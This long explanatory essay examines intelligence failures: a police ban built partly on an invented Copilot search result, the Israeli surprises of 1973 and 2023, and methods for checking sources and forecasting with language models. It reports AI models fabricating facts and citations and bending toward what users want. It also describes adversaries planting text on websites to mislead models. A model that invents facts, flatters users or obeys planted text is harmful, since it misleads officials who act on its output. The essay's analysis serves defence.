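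A member of the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for searching and drafting. They called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model invents. The figure of 5,000 officers came from a person, and Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted to MPs that it was a "professional assumption".

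Most of the table remains unattributed. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query, but it did not publish a list. Copilot was not to blame for every exaggeration. An officer misstated the number of burned flags at the meeting of 7 October. The police also told the group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns, when the force had consulted only the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity. The Trust's representative had warned officers that he did not speak for local Jews.

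The invented match got most of the attention, but it was only one line of background about where Maccabi had played before, and it probably did the least damage. The UK Football Policing Unit, in a review quoted by the Committee, called the force's view of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point" for the ban. The statements about Amsterdam were mostly distortions of real incidents, which are harder to spot than an invented match.

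### Why nobody caught the errors

Cooke's central finding was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The force had spoken only to Dutch police. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that officers had not asked their counterparts in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026). The force heard many objections to the fans' visit from other local groups but did not consult the local Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban.

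The chair's request on 9 October for a clearer rationale may have made matters worse. Such a request invites people to look for supporting material, which an AI search can produce with very little effort. The KGB's headquarters had a similar problem when it demanded reports of Western war preparations and received them. A better request would have asked for contrary evidence.

Missing records made the errors hard to trace. Nobody recorded the video call of 1 October. The West Midlands officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. According to the force's records, the Dutch commanders mentioned about 2,000 officers in Amsterdam. The commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the figure of 5,000 they gave on the call was for an Israeli national team match in Paris. Without the notes, nobody can tell whether the Dutch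 commanders misspoke, the British officer misheard, or someone later put a number in the wrong place.

The force had an intelligence unit that could have caught some of this. Cooke found that parts of the 24 October report never passed through the unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The Committee found evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that Guildford and his assistant chief constable did not at first know about it. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. By then, others in the force knew Copilot had been used. He corrected the record in writing on 12 January. The Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticized him for not finding out after MPs had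 asked him the same question five weeks earlier.

The Committee thought that the advisory group, which received the assessment, should also have compared the police account of the violence in Amsterdam with the public record. Members may have found this difficult. Cooke noted that the police sent an unusually large and senior delegation, and argued so strongly that the group had little choice but to agree. The chair asked for the October report to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the group had no means of testing whether it was.

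### The investigations since

On 14 January 2026, the day of Cooke's letter, Mahmood told Parliament that Guildford no longer had her confidence, according to the Associated Press's *UK government urges police official to quit over ban* (2026). Guildford retired two days later. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police, opened its own inquiry the following Monday, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

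In August the IOPC, as the office is known, announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It suspects that Guildford did not ensure proper scrutiny of the October report. The office has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

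The inspectorate's later full report recommends that chief constables apply firm quality checks to any intelligence product made with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Members of safety advisory groups should declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify its output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

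At another force, Derbyshire, the IOPC (2026) is investigating a detective who allegedly used Copilot to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal cases. The force had authorized Copilot for drafting and summarizing, provided nobody entered operational or personal data. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could accidentally commit misconduct if their force's rules on AI were unclear. A ban or policy only helps if staff know when they are using AI, and many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results.

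### Checking a draft claim by claim

Cooke's table of errors is also a good model for checking a machine-written draft. His inspectors compared each statement with the best available evidence. The same method works before an official reads the assessment, when corrections can still help.

The checker begins by splitting the text into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The police report combined several accusations about Amsterdam, and Cooke separated them. "500–600 fans threw innocent people into the river" makes at least three claims, about how many fans took part, who went into the water and who put them there. A reader who remembers that somebody ended up in a canal may accept the whole sentence. Splitting also reveals loosely defined categories. Cooke counted three recorded incidents involving flags, while the Committee counted two in which people tore flags down. Both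 counts can be right if the third incident was the single reported attempt to burn a flag.

Each claim then needs an original source, meaning the document, recording or witness that first supplied the information. A chatbot's answer does not count, nor does an earlier briefing that relied on it. For the West Ham match, the original source would be a fixture list, which would have shown that West Ham and Maccabi played in different European competitions that season. If the checker finds no source, they should delete the claim or mark it as unsupported, because the lack of a source for an event that many people would have recorded is evidence that it did not happen.

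After finding the source of a claim, a checker has to confirm that it supports the claim. The figure of 5,000 officers did come from the call with the Dutch police, but it referred to Paris. The river claim also had a real source, but it reversed the roles. A program that searched the Dutch reports for "thrown" and "canal" would have found a match and might have approved the sentence. The checker has to compare who did what to whom, when, where and how many times. Language models are now good at this comparison when they have the claim and the exact passage side by side, and they can do hundreds in the time a person needs for one.

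Accounts of the Birmingham case contain errors that people could make without a language model, which shows how easily source checking goes wrong. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reported that Cooke had found the chief constable, Guildford, compiling false intelligence with AI himself. But Cooke's letter attributes the search to the force and does not name Guildford as the person who ran it. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, wrongly describes the invented match as one between Maccabi and Aston Villa. The IOPC's August statement says the paper of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, although the group had agreed the ban on 16 October.

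Next, the checker rates the source. NATO forces traditionally use two grades, a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The Dutch police had excellent access because they were there, but they might have had reasons to slant their account, and Guildford suggested to MPs that politicians had pressed them to change it. The Committee therefore compared their account with the Amsterdam mayor's letter of November 2024 and a Dutch inspectorate's report of May 2025, and found the same broad picture in all three. The mayor wrote partly on behalf of the police chief, so the letter adds less independent support than it seems to, and the inspectorate's report probably adds more.

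A single reliability grade for Copilot on this scale would be little guide to its answers about West Ham or the weather, because the two may come from quite different material. The grade should apply to the document each answer is based on, if there is one.

Finally, the checker marks which statements are inferences. If the police had written "We assume that about 5,000 officers took part", the estimate would still have been poor, but a member of the advisory group could have asked why they assumed it. Similarly, officers or a machine combined several pieces of information into the statement about fans with links to the Israeli army and presented it as a fact. Directive 203 already requires US analysts to distinguish reported information from assumptions and judgements. Language models tend to blur this distinction unless someone instructs them to keep it, because a summary reads better without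 the qualifications.

Checking sources this way takes time. Cooke's team collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Thorne points out that if a person has to check every significant claim an AI system makes, some of the time it saved is lost. In a crisis, the checker can begin with the claims that the judgement depends on, which can be found by deleting each claim in turn and seeing whether the conclusion still stands. In the October report, the case for a ban changes little without the West Ham match, but it loses most of its force without the claim that 500–600 fans attacked Muslims. Checking a few minor claims at random is still worthwhile, because a false one that takes a minute to disprove suggests that nobody has checked the rest.

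### Directive 206 and the citing of machines

Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), is the companion to Directive 203 and sets formal sourcing rules for American intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to cite the reports and other information on which their judgements depend, in enough detail for a reader with the right clearance to find them. Analysts also add source descriptors, which are short notes on anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, possible bias or the age of the information. A source summary statement can describe the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and explain which sources matter most.

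British police did not have to follow an American directive, but a descriptor would have helped the advisory group judge the evidence. An honest one for the Amsterdam claims might have read, "One officer's email about an unrecorded call, combined with official Dutch reports and an AI search that nobody has verified." The chair had already asked for evidence the group could rely on, and members could have seen from this note that some of what they had was too weak.

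The directive predates language models that can draft an assessment, and their output is hard to cite. A normal citation lets the reader retrieve what the analyst saw, but a language model asked the same question a week later may give a different answer, because its output varies and its developer may have updated it. The agency can solve that problem by saving the question, the answer, the date and the model's exact version. But this record proves only that the model gave that answer, and is not evidence that Maccabi played West Ham.

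In most cases, it makes more sense to treat the model as part of the method than as a source. If it found a Dutch report, the analyst reads and cites the report, and states separately that an AI system found and summarized it. But if a model counts the vehicles in each of 50,000 satellite images, no person has made that count, so the assessment has to cite the machine's result, along with the images, the model's version and its measured error rate. A model's forecast also needs its own citation, since it is new information of a sort and its value depends on the model's past accuracy.

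Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for these records. Thorne warns that the explanation may be more generated text with little connection to how the model reached that answer. He lists questions a defence lawyer might ask instead, and an official about to act on a warning has good reason to ask them too. They include what information the system received, whether anyone compared every claim with the original evidence, and whether there is a complete record of the exchange.

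### How often models invent things

Language models have become much better at most tasks since 2023, but some of the best ones still guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured this in autumn 2026 with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model must answer from memory. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

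| Model | Month tested (2026) | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that the model guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, not that 59% of its statements are false. A model that knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the other 20 gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that knows only 50 answers but guesses on 11% of the rest gives about six wrong answers and admits ignorance more than 40 times. The second model is safer to quote, even though it knows less. In warning work, its admissions of ignorance can also help collectors decide where to look.

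The differences between models in the table matter more than any single figure. Models of similar general ability differ greatly in how readily they guess, so an agency can reduce the problem considerably by choosing one that guesses less. It should then test the model itself on questions like those its analysts ask, because a general test may contain little about subjects such as Sudanese militias.

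Small error rates also add up over a long document. Suppose an assessment contains 40 factual claims and each has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. At a rate of 0.5% per claim, it is still about 18%. An official who reads a few such assessments every morning will therefore come across an invented fact fairly often.

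Models can also invent citations. In *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two early models write short literature reviews, then looked up the works they cited. The cited work did not exist in 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4. Many citations to real works also contained serious mistakes. Both models are long obsolete, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the drop between them shows how quickly complete inventions became rarer, which leaves the checker with less obvious errors.

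### What retrieval of documents fixes

The standard remedy is retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer and attaches references. The model can therefore use material that was not in its training data, such as a cable that arrived this morning or a restricted file. A reader can also open a reference and check it in a few seconds, instead of spending an hour searching for the source.

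An AI system can retrieve a real document and still cite a passage that does not support its sentence. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that answered from databases of real cases. In 17% to 33% of their responses, the tools gave false answers or cited real sources that did not support what they had written. The tests date from 2024, and today's models read much more accurately. Still, a reference to a real document makes a mistaken sentence look more trustworthy, and a hurried reader is unlikely to open the document.

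Copilot may already have had this advantage. Cooke describes it as a search tool, yet it produced a football match that had never happened. Neither inquiry published the query or the full answer, so it is unclear whether Copilot misread a web page or found nothing relevant and invented the match. More accurate reading would fix the first fault, but the second requires a model that reports when a search finds nothing relevant.

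Retrieval cannot make the documents it finds more reliable. If an adversary plants a false story on twenty news sites, the model can cite all twenty accurately, and only tracing the story to its origin is likely to expose it.

The wording of a search also affects which evidence reaches the draft. If someone asks for examples of disorder caused by Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters, the answer will list only disorder, and every example may be true. Asking what happened at each of the club's recent away matches would also bring up the matches without disorder. A checker who goes through the first answer line by line will find nothing wrong, because the draft never included the evidence that would have changed the assessment.

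## Testing the judgement against rival explanations

An assessment can get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the same facts may fit several explanations. Analysts who have settled on one explanation tend to ask whether each new report could fit it. Nearly any report can, so they keep believing it without asking whether another explanation would have predicted the evidence better. Israel was disastrously surprised this way twice, fifty years apart, although its intelligence services held much of the relevant evidence both times.

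### The exercise on the Suez Canal

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. An inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, put most of the blame for the surprise on military intelligence.

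In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) described a belief that Israeli officers called "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt still lacked this, so military intelligence concluded that neither country would attack. But the conception was out of date, because Egypt had by then decided to fight a limited war without that air power.

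Numerous warning reports arrived in the days before the attack. The forces facing Israel were larger than ever before, but analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those in earlier years. *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, in The Times of Israel, quotes testimony that the signs were read "as data of a drill". The Soviet Union also evacuated the families of its personnel from Egypt and Syria, and the Agranat Commission later faulted Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, for not fully disclosing this.

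Zeira's department began to lose confidence on 5 October but still rated war as "low probability". At about 4.30 the next morning, after receiving new intelligence, he reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

The belief also limited the search for evidence against it. The Agranat Commission found that Zeira had not used additional measures that might have revealed important information. No other body in the country evaluated intelligence, so ministers had no competing assessment. Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and the army relied on that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves.

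The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar. Shalev testified that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but his department's documents never departed from it. The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week before the war. The size of the forces facing him was reason enough, even if he did not know what Egypt intended.

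Some historians and commentators dispute this account. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the time disprove the commission's focus on the conception. It also reports that one commissioner, Yadin, had asked the prime minister's confidants about a cabinet post hours before agreeing to join the commission. If the article is right, the politicians deserve more of the blame. But the analysts did explain the deployment as an exercise and continue to rate war as unlikely.

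### The captured Hamas plan

Hamas and its allies attacked Israel from Gaza at 6.29 am on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army found that some 5,500 attackers crossed the border through 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The attackers killed more than 1,200 people.

Israeli military intelligence already had a version of the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". According to the German broadcaster DW, Hamas intended to launch a surprise attack on the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and take hostages. In May 2022 the division's intelligence staff circulated a detailed analysis with maps and a scenario of the attack.

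Most senior officers who discussed the document saw it as a guide to how Hamas was building up its forces, and did not expect Hamas to use it soon. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that they held this view even though Hamas was rehearsing the capture of communities and bases. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence, one of them identified as "V.", insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Some of their warnings resurfaced in the weeks before the attack. Border sentries also repeatedly raised the alarm, according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

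The senior officers had paid some attention to the plan. At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on it, according to Ynet. He thought Hamas might achieve surprise, for example, by disguising an attack as a drill, as Egypt had done. Nothing came of the order. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, who headed the division by October 2023, had never been told about the plan. On 1 October 2023, a junior officer in the Gaza Division came across the document and recognized its importance. Lawfare reports that the officer discussed it with other junior staff but did not take it to senior commanders.

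Israeli officers knew the story of 1973 well, but knowing about the danger of a fixed belief was evidently not enough for them to recognize one. When Aviv Kochavi was head of military intelligence, he wrote a newspaper article about how that failure had influenced him and about the danger of an organization that has no doubts. He was chief of staff in 2022, when the Hamas plan circulated.

### What the inquiries have found

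The army investigated itself first, and in February 2025 it admitted a "complete failure" to prevent the attack and said it had grossly underestimated Hamas (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). A panel of former officers under Sami Turgeman then reviewed the army's investigations and found many of them inadequate. The panel's November 2025 report, quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*, concluded that army units had already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence". Israel National News lists the panel's six causes, including a mistaken perception of Hamas and the neglect of Jericho Wall.

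The army had never properly investigated its handling of the plan, so it gave that task to another retired general, Roni Numa, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*. Numa's team has not finished, but in July 2026 the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, drawing on an Israeli broadcast, reported the team's preliminary findings. The team blames the army's interpretation of its intelligence rather than a lack of information. For years, under three chiefs of staff, the army believed that fear of Israel's response was restraining Hamas, and even detailed intelligence did not change that belief.

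The preliminary findings also suggest that the army had known about the plan for longer than it first said. The army's own investigation had found that military intelligence was unaware of the plan in May 2021, but Numa's team traced reports of a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences back to 2016 and 2017.

All of these inquiries were the army's own, and they reveal little about the politicians. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for an independent state commission. Karmel explains in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that the commission would have to publish an interim report within a year of its creation. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) notes that Benjamin Netanyahu, the caretaker prime minister, has long opposed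 such a commission.

### What more data and automation changed

In 1973 Israeli analysts had to infer an attack from troop movements and evacuations. By 2023 Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had uncovered Hamas's attack plan, and cameras and sensors monitored the fence. Technical collection gave Israel much better evidence than it had in 1973, but senior officers still judged it by what they already believed about Hamas.

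Automation may also have removed some of the people most likely to question that belief. Numa said he was amazed that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace their eavesdroppers. An Arabic speaker who knows the culture may notice that a routine order sounds unusually nervous, while a transcript records only the words. Current language models can interpret a conversation far better than the transcription software of 2023, but someone still has to ask them what is unusual about it.

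Better search could have corrected at least one mistake. Felesteen, a Palestinian newspaper that carried a longer version of the report on Numa's findings, says the senior officers who saw the 2022 document did not know about the earlier versions. They treated the plan as a new idea, though Hamas had been developing it for years. A program that searched the army's files could have put the versions side by side in seconds. Seeing them together would have made the plan harder to dismiss as an aspiration, though it might not have changed anyone's mind.

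### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, developed a method for this problem. A hypothesis here is any possible explanation or outcome that evidence can test. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer observed that analysts usually pick the likeliest answer and look for evidence that supports it. They find plenty, but most of it would support other answers too. His method makes them compare all the answers at once, in eight steps:

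1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and things that should have happened but have not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that fits all of them equally well.
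5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would show that the judgement is mistaken.

A simplified table for early October 1973 might look like this:

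| Evidence or assumption | Egypt is holding an exercise | Egypt and Syria will attack | They fear an Israeli attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops have massed at the canal | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The deployment is larger than ever before | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Soviet families are leaving both countries | Fits very poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Egypt will not fight without more air power | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |

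The troops at the canal were the most visible sign, but step 4 removes them because they don't help distinguish the hypotheses. The evacuation is much more useful because Moscow had little reason to fly families home for an Egyptian exercise, but good reason to do so if it expected a war. In Bayesian terms, the evacuation has a high likelihood ratio for an attack over an exercise.

The last row is the conception, the assumption about air power. Heuer asks analysts to list their assumptions alongside the evidence because assumptions often decide the outcome of the analysis. Here, this assumption is the only item that counts against an attack. In step 6, analysts ask what would happen if it were wrong. Without it, the exercise is the weakest of the three explanations, and the other two remain.

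Those two explanations call for different responses, since calling up reserves could frighten a nervous neighbour further. Step 8 would therefore be to look for signs that distinguish them. An army planning to cross a canal brings bridging equipment to the water, while one expecting an attack is more likely to lay mines there.

Anyone who fills in this table today knows that Egypt attacked. An analyst in 1973 might have blamed the evacuation on a quarrel between Moscow and its allies, and marked it as consistent with an exercise. The method cannot prevent this, but it leaves a record that a colleague can challenge.

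### Whether the method works

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them early in their careers. A randomly chosen half had half a day of training in it. Everyone then had to judge which of four local tribes a man captured in an invented region came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as the language a person spoke, were in each tribe. By Bayes's rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

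Of the analysts who used the method, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would have given 25%. With so few analysts, the true effect could be a large improvement or a large deterioration, but the result gives no reason to expect much benefit.

The analysts' written work helps explain why. The trained group more often considered which evidence separated the tribes (80%, against 32% of the untrained group) and checked whether the answer depended on a few items (60% against 4%). But only 12% of the trained group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Those shares are base rates, or how common each possibility is before considering the specific evidence, and Heuer's method includes no instructions for using them. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed his rule of choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence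 against it, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities from the same experiment. The group using the method gave probabilities that were more often inconsistent with one another and slightly less accurate.

Earlier studies were even smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 participants, in which the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with.

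In the tribe experiment, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and promised that the evidence was true. Real analysts have to think of hypotheses themselves and allow for lies, so the puzzle left out part of what the method is for. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Their argument is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about thinking of alternatives, which the experiment did not test. The table is also a useful record for whoever reviews the judgement later. Analysts should probably use the table to lay out the argument and work out the probabilities separately.

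Another weakness is that the method examines one row at a time, so a copied report can take up a second row and count twice.

### Arguing the other side

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement. Israeli military intelligence created a unit for this after 1973 and still had one in October 2023, so such a unit is no guarantee against a fixed belief.

One weakness is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which one member had been told to disagree. The sincere dissenters led their groups to produce more and better ideas. An assigned advocate can still find errors, but colleagues can more easily disregard the objections.

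A study of nine groups of students supports the same conclusion. All the groups used a shared version of Heuer's method and showed confirmation bias, but the bias was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. The result is weak because each group had only three students. Still, it suggests that an agency should look for people who already disagree before it assigns someone to pretend to disagree.

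Asking people to argue against themselves has better support. In a 1984 experiment, participants imagined how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way, and they became less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. Dhami and colleagues also cite a training game that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. An analyst in 2022 could have tried the first technique by asking, "If Hamas had stopped rehearsing attacks on our bases, would I have taken that as a sign of restraint?" If so, the rehearsals should have counted as evidence against restraint.

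### Rival explanations from a machine

A language model can write twenty explanations of a troop movement in less than a minute. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such explanations are. The researchers took 988 cases from sources such as accident investigations, company accounts and scientific papers, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs. Human experts judged 1,500 of these comparisons, and their ranking of the models was almost the same as the judging model's.

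The three best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ranked above the hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents, and the other twelve ranked below. Developers have since released stronger models. But a finished report is easier to beat than the people who wrote it, because it leaves out many of the ideas they considered and rejected. In the accident investigations, which are perhaps the closest to intelligence work, only one model ranked above the experts' documents.

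The researchers also let the models use 12 techniques from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including Heuer's method. This helped some models and hurt others, among them Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. One cause of the worse results was a model narrowing its list of hypotheses too early. An agency that uses these techniques should therefore save the model's first list.

In both Israeli cases, though, somebody had already thought of the right explanation. Zeira's analysts considered war and rated it unlikely, and V. insisted that Hamas could carry out its plan. An AI system would have contributed little by adding "Hamas may attack" to a list. It could have been more useful by comparing each week's new rehearsals with both explanations and showing how many of them analysts had needed to explain away to keep the official view.

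A machine also has no career at stake, so it can send every general an objection that might damage a sergeant's career. But this makes its objections easier to ignore. When analysts risk their reputations on an unpopular view, officials have some reason to think they mean it. A program told to object to everything will do so even when the judgement is right, so officials have to look at the reasons it gives. Having no career doesn't make a model independent, either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that the most accurate models are often the most easily swayed by a user who wants a particular answer.

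Models also show confirmation bias. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a classic psychological test, in which the player sees three numbers and tries to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets and being told whether they fit. A player who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers" should try 1, 2, 3, because a "yes" would prove the guess wrong. The models often proposed sets that fitted their guess instead. Instructions of a kind first designed for people raised their success rate from 42% to 56%.

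*DERELAB* (2026) tested how models respond to evidence against a conclusion they have already reached. It found significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion, then maintained in the same answer that the conclusion still followed. On 5 October 1973, Zeira's department similarly called war unlikely even though it had begun to doubt its assessment. Giving one model more time to reason reduced its bias, so today's leading models may do better.

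### Asking several models

If one model may be stuck on the conventional explanation, an agency can ask others, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. It measured error as the difference between the probability a model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly.

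That figure exaggerates how alike the models are, because shared caution alone can make errors correlate. If two people who had never met both answered "about 50%" to every question, they would both be about 50 points too low whenever the event happened and about 50 points too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a measure that avoids this problem. It counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models. An agency that buys the three best models may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

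The evidence that models favour the conventional view is less direct. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more accurate models also agree more closely with people's combined forecasts. Some of that agreement is expected, because the human consensus is usually right. But a surprise is a case in which the consensus was wrong, so a model that follows it closely will probably be wrong too.

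Spiro also compared the subjects on which models and people were overconfident, and found a similar pattern in human forecasts made before ChatGPT existed. This would make sense if the models had learned the bias from human writing, though the comparison covered only five subject areas. On average, the same models overestimated how often the events in the questions would happen, so they had no general tendency to predict that nothing would happen. Their bias in a particular case may depend more on what they have read.

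What a model reads also depends on the agency. In 2023, a model with access to the Israeli army's files would have found years of assessments that Hamas was deterred, and a few objections from junior staff. If it had weighed these views by number or by rank, it would have repeated the official one. One remedy is to give a second model only the raw reports and compare the two answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, supports this approach, reporting that giving models separate evidence stops them from following one another. It also reports that discussion improved forecasts when the models were different, but not when they were copies of the same one.

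The choice of models also matters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined the forecasts of five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but removing it hurt the best combination more than removing any other model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The sample was small, but Peng and colleagues found something similar across 70 forecasting systems. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair of weaker models did as well as the strongest model or better. For warning, an agency should therefore choose at least one model because it disagrees with the others, provided it is also reasonably accurate.

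### When the adversary supplies the evidence

An adversary may plant evidence for the wrong explanation. In 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise, and Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes the deception as successful at both the strategic and tactical levels. The deception's plausibility depended on what Israeli analysts already believed. A deceiver who knows what the target believes needs to supply only a little more evidence for it.

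Heuer warns against rejecting deception just because nobody has found signs of it, since good deception leaves few. He recommends keeping it as a hypothesis until evidence disproves it or a systematic search finds nothing. But the search needs an end, because otherwise analysts could explain any observation as deception, including the museum repairs on the KGB's list.

In step 6 of Heuer's method, the analyst asks whether the other side knows about a source, could have altered what it reports, and would gain by doing so. Heuer also suggests adding a scale to the table for how easily someone could fake each item. A speech or an online post costs almost nothing, whereas moving several divisions or sending home thousands of relatives is expensive and disruptive. Even expensive actions can mislead, as in the Egyptian exercise, where the troops were real and only their stated purpose was false.

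Language models make it easier to fake evidence, since one person can now produce hundreds of plausible articles, posts and documents. An adversary who knows which websites an agency's models read can also target the models by putting misleading material there, including text that is meant to influence a machine and that an analyst may never see. If several agencies use similar models, the same material may mislead all of them, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An agency can limit the damage by treating everything a model reads as evidence and never as instructions. It can also run the analysis again without the sources an adversary could most easily have written. If the warning or the reassurance then disappears, an analyst should examine those sources before anyone relies on the result.

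## Estimating how likely the event is

After comparing the possible explanations, analysts have to tell an official how likely the feared event is. On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence called war a "low probability", which might have meant 1% or 30%. An official could reasonably carry on as normal at 1% but call up reserves at 30%. Giving a number removes the ambiguity and lets someone check later how good the forecasts were.

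People and AI systems both have public records of numerical forecasts. On ordinary questions about the next few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. But few of those questions are about surprise attacks, so the records are limited evidence of how well either can forecast one.

### How scoring works

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For one yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

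B = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

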